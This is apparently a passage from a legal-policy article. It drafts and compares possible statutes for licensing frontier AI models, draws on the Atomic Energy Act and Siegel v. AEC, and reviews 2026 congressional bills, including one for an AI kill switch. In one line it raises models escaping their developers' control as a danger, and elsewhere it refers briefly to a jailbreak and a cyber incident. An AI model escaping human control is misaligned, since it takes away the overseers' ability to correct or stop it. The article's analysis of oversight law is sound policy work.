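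The statute would need a separate rule for renewals. Under section 558(c) of the APA, if the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies on time to renew it, the old license stays in force until the agency decides. That would have protected Intercity only until Hoover refused the renewal. A new statute could keep the old license in force until a court had ruled, unless the Secretary showed the court that waiting would be dangerous.

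Finally, the Secretary should have to give written reasons, so that a court can compare them with the grounds in the statute. Congress should state that the APA's provisions on court review apply, since ECRA's exemption made Lutnick's order so hard to challenge. It should also let company lawyers with security clearances see classified test results.

### Three drafts

Suppose the first draft copies the 1912 pattern:

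> No person may release a covered model except under and in accordance with a license, which the Secretary of Commerce shall issue on application. The license shall state the authorized uses. A person who violates this section commits a misdemeanor.

This wording gives the Secretary the power to require a license and little else. If he refused a developer a license, the developer could ask a court for mandamus and should win, as Intercity did. The Secretary could argue that the word "authorized" gives him some choice, but since Loper Bright a judge would decide independently what the word means. If the Secretary limited a model to medical research and the developer sold it to banks, a prosecutor would face the same argument that defeated the government in Zenith.

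However, the draft would be very safe from constitutional challenge, because it delegates almost nothing and does not let an official use the license to punish a developer's opinions. Since the official would have to license everyone, he also could not use the license to stop a dangerous model.

The second draft is shorter:

> No person may release a frontier model without a license. The Secretary may grant licenses in the public interest.

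The draft now lets the Secretary refuse a license. He would also claim the power to attach conditions, but the draft doesn't mention them. It also sets no penalty, and prosecutors could not charge a crime for which Congress had provided no punishment. The government might still get an injunction, as it did against the Homewood radio station in 1929.

If the court accepted that releasing a model is speech, a developer's best challenge would be under the First Amendment, because "public interest" is no more definite than the permit standard the Supreme Court rejected in the Birmingham parade case. Otherwise, the developer could argue that Congress had delegated too much power.

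That second argument would be stronger here than it was against the radio laws, because this draft has no other provisions that give "public interest" a meaning. The Secretary could refuse a model because it helps hackers, uses too much electricity, threatens jobs or gives answers he considers biased, and each refusal would arguably serve the public interest. A court might still uphold the draft by reading it to cover only safety, but the court would have to supply nearly all of the standard itself.

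The third draft lists findings, factors and procedures:

1. A developer needs a license to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any other model that the Secretary designates, after notice, because of its results on the tests in paragraph 3.
2. The Secretary shall grant the license unless he finds, on substantial evidence, that release would significantly help people attack critical infrastructure or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that no license condition would adequately reduce the danger.
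3. He shall consider the model's results on tests for those dangers, the security of its weights, whether similar models are already available, and the cost of delay. He shall not consider the developer's opinions or the political views in the model's answers.
4. He may make rules to carry out this Act and attach conditions concerning security, testing and access.
5. He shall decide within 45 days and give written reasons. A court may extend this once, by 30 days. If he misses the deadline, the license issues.
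6. A developer that knowingly releases a model without a license, or breaks a condition of its license, owes up to 2 percent of its annual revenue. The Secretary may revoke a license for a serious breach, after notice and a hearing.
7. The developer may appeal any decision to the D.C. Circuit.

This draft grants all four powers. Mandamus would help an applicant only if the Secretary withheld a license that had already issued under the deadline. The major questions doctrine would have little bearing, because Congress itself would have made the major decision. A delegation challenge would probably fail, because Congress named the harms. The First Amendment would remain a risk, because the tests depend on a model's answers, but the draft includes the definite standard, quick decision and court review that the speech cases require.

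A developer denied a license would usually do best to argue that the evidence did not support the Secretary's finding. In the June dispute, for example, Anthropic could have cited paragraph 3 and argued that GPT-5.5 could already find the same software flaws, so Fable gave attackers little help. The Secretary would have had to answer in writing. If his answer was poor, a court could have set aside that denial without deciding whether the government may license models at all.

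| | First draft (1912 pattern) | Second draft ("public interest") | Third draft (findings and procedures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a license | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse one | No | Yes | Yes, on listed grounds |
| Attach conditions | Not clearly | Not clearly | Yes, on listed subjects |
| Punish a breach or revoke | Only clearly for having no license | No | Yes |
| Best challenge | Mandamus after a refusal | Vague standard for speech, or excessive delegation | Too little evidence for the finding |

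### The Atomic Energy Act

Congress has licensed a dangerous technology under a standard much looser than the third draft's. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the Atomic Energy Commission license civilian reactors, subject to "the common defense and security" and "the health and safety of the public". The D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) is the leading decision on how much freedom this gave the commission.

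Florida Power & Light had applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, argued that the commission had to consider whether Cuba might bomb them at any time until 2011. The commission refused to hear evidence on this, saying that no practical design could protect a reactor against every modern weapon and that defending the country was the military's job.

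The court upheld the commission. Judge Carl McGowan called the Act "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave an agency without prescribing how to proceed. He found nothing in it that required the commission to consider enemy attack. He read "common defense and security" as referring to keeping nuclear material and secrets out of the wrong hands, and "health and safety" as referring to accidents. An applicant had to show that its plant was secure against the applicant's own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but did not have to show that the plant was secure against enemy attack.

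The D.C. Circuit cited Siegel for the agency's licensing discretion in 1984 and 1992, according to the case-citation site Syfert. The case is good evidence that courts will accept broad discretion when Congress plainly grants it, but weaker evidence that such a grant is constitutional, because Siegel did not argue that Congress had delegated too much. He was also a neighbor who wanted a stricter review, and a court might examine the standard more closely if a company had lost its license under it.

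The Act also gave the commission more guidance than its two broad phrases suggest. For reactors used in research and development, Congress told the commission to impose only "the minimum amount" of regulation that its duties allowed. A committee of independent experts had to report on every power reactor, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw the whole program. McGowan could work out what "security" meant because the rest of the Act dealt with particular dangers, but a judge reading the second draft would not have that help.

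Siegel also matters to people who want strict AI licensing, because broad discretion lets an official ignore a danger as well as act on it. If a statute required the Secretary only to protect "the common defense and security", he could decide that stopping foreign spies from stealing a model's weights was the government's job rather than the developer's, and license a developer with poor security. If Congress wants him to consider theft, it should make theft a required factor, as paragraph 3 of the third draft does.

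An earlier case concerned licensing in stages. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and another license to operate it. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a construction permit for a reactor that labor unions had opposed. It held that the commission did not need "compelling reasons" to allow construction near a large city, and it would not assume that the commission would abuse its powers at the operating stage. Congress could likewise require one license to train a model and another to release it. But by the second stage the developer might have spent billions of dollars on the model, and the official would be under great pressure to approve it.

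### The bills before Congress

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) says the bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release. The agency would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

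Mills calls the review mandatory but does not mention any power to refuse a release. Gottheimer also argued for access in June, when he complained that Trump's voluntary framework "lacks real teeth" and said developers must share dangerous models with the government before release, according to his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). If the bill requires only sharing, NSA testers who found that a model could help design a pathogen could not use the bill to stop its release. If it also lets the agency block a model, the listed dangers would be a fairly definite standard, and the remaining questions would be about deadlines, reasons and appeals.

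Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, looks more like licensing. Nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a testing program at the Department of Energy. According to LegisLetter's page of the same name, the threshold is 10^26 operations and the program would end after seven years. But the bill requires only compliance with the program, so a developer that handed over everything the department asked for would seem free to deploy a model that had done badly in the tests. The contents page of Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft lists a similar program, with an "obligation to participate".

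Warner's bill would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. As PolicyRisk describes the bill, the government could delay a release for three weeks but not prevent it.

Warner's minimum fine is $100,000 a day and Hawley's is $1 million. A developer earning $10 billion a year from a model would take in about $27 million a day, so Warner's minimum would cost it less than half a percent of that revenue and Hawley's less than 4 percent. Courts could impose more, but a company that expected the minimum might decide to pay it.

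*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Bernie Sanders is sponsoring with Representative Greg Casar, comes closest among current bills to requiring approval before release. According to a summary from Sanders's office, it would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established "clear rules and model review processes". The agency could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison or, for a company, the "corporate death penalty". The bill would therefore forbid the activity, let the agency impose conditions and punish violations. The agency could presumably refuse a model through its review process, but the summary states no grounds for refusal beyond safety and security.

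The bill's definition of superintelligence is its greatest legal weakness. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that this already describes several models on the market. The Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids, and a court would take that requirement very seriously when the penalty is 20 years in prison. The pause also has no stated end date, so an agency that never finished its rules would in effect refuse everyone.

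Senators were meanwhile negotiating a bipartisan bill. The draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) says the Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A power to block differs from a license because a developer may go ahead unless the government objects. "Reasonable steps" is also a better standard than "unacceptable risk" because courts have long experience of judging whether people took reasonable care, though much less of judging it for frontier models.

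Overriding state laws would make careful drafting more important, because if a court then struck down the federal system, developers might face neither state nor federal rules. Congress could guard against this by suspending state laws only while the federal system was in force. In its letter, ARI opposes trading state laws for a federal system in any case, and asks Congress to set minimum requirements that states can add to.

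None of these proposals seems close to passing. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and Warner's in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

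An earlier bill that lapsed in this way would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. Its sponsors cited testimony to the previous U.S. Congress that the government "may lack authorities" to respond to the dangers of frontier models. A company challenging a license under an older law would probably quote that passage.

### Objections to licensing by statute

One objection to licensing is that an official who can refuse a license can help his friends and hurt his critics. The June order gave people reason to worry about this. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. He called the order a "standardless export letter" and argued that Congress should set standards and a process.

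Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a licensing power of this kind days before his company received the letter. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of a model that outside assessors found too risky, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Written reasons would provide some of that protection, because a company could compare the reasons for its refusal with those for a rival's approval, but they would provide much less if the important reasons were classified.

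Capture is nearly the opposite worry, that the largest companies will gain control of the licensing system and use it to keep out competitors. Amodei's support for licensing will not reassure people with this worry, since Anthropic can afford lawyers and testers that a start-up cannot. ARI's letter proposes that the government write the safety standards and that independent auditors check compliance. This would stop companies from setting their own rules, but officials might still depend on them for expertise. A high compute threshold would spare most small developers. A standard limited to particular dangers would also help, because officials could not refuse a newcomer on the ground that the market already had enough models.

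Rules can also become outdated, as the 1912 Act's did within ten years. The third draft's threshold of 10^26 operations could become outdated if better training methods produce dangerous models with fewer operations, although the power to designate other models would help with that. The closed list of dangers is a more serious problem because it would not let the Secretary refuse a license on the ground that a model tends to escape its developer's control, which is one of ARI's main concerns.

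Congress could add that danger now, but it cannot list dangers nobody has thought of. President Eisenhower made this point to Congress in 1954, saying "it would be unwise to try to anticipate by law" every problem of atomic power. A broader list would make the statute last longer but would give courts less to enforce. Hawley's seven-year limit is another answer, since it would force Congress to revisit the subject, but Congress could miss the date, as it recently did when the DPA lapsed.

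Some legislators prefer a narrow emergency power to a licensing system. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its models, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says this would include ordering a company to shut down a model.

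Such a power would burden developers much less than licensing, because most of them would never receive an order. It would also suit Lutnick's aim in June better than an export law did. But the government would usually use it only after something had gone wrong, which is too late if the model's weights have already been published.

An emergency power could also be open to favoritism. The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, but both serve the same President, so consulting them would not replace review by a judge. Congress could make an order expire after 14 days unless the government persuades a court to extend it. Under that rule, an order issued on June 12 would have expired on June 26, four days before Lutnick withdrew his, unless the government had shown a judge its evidence about the jailbreak.
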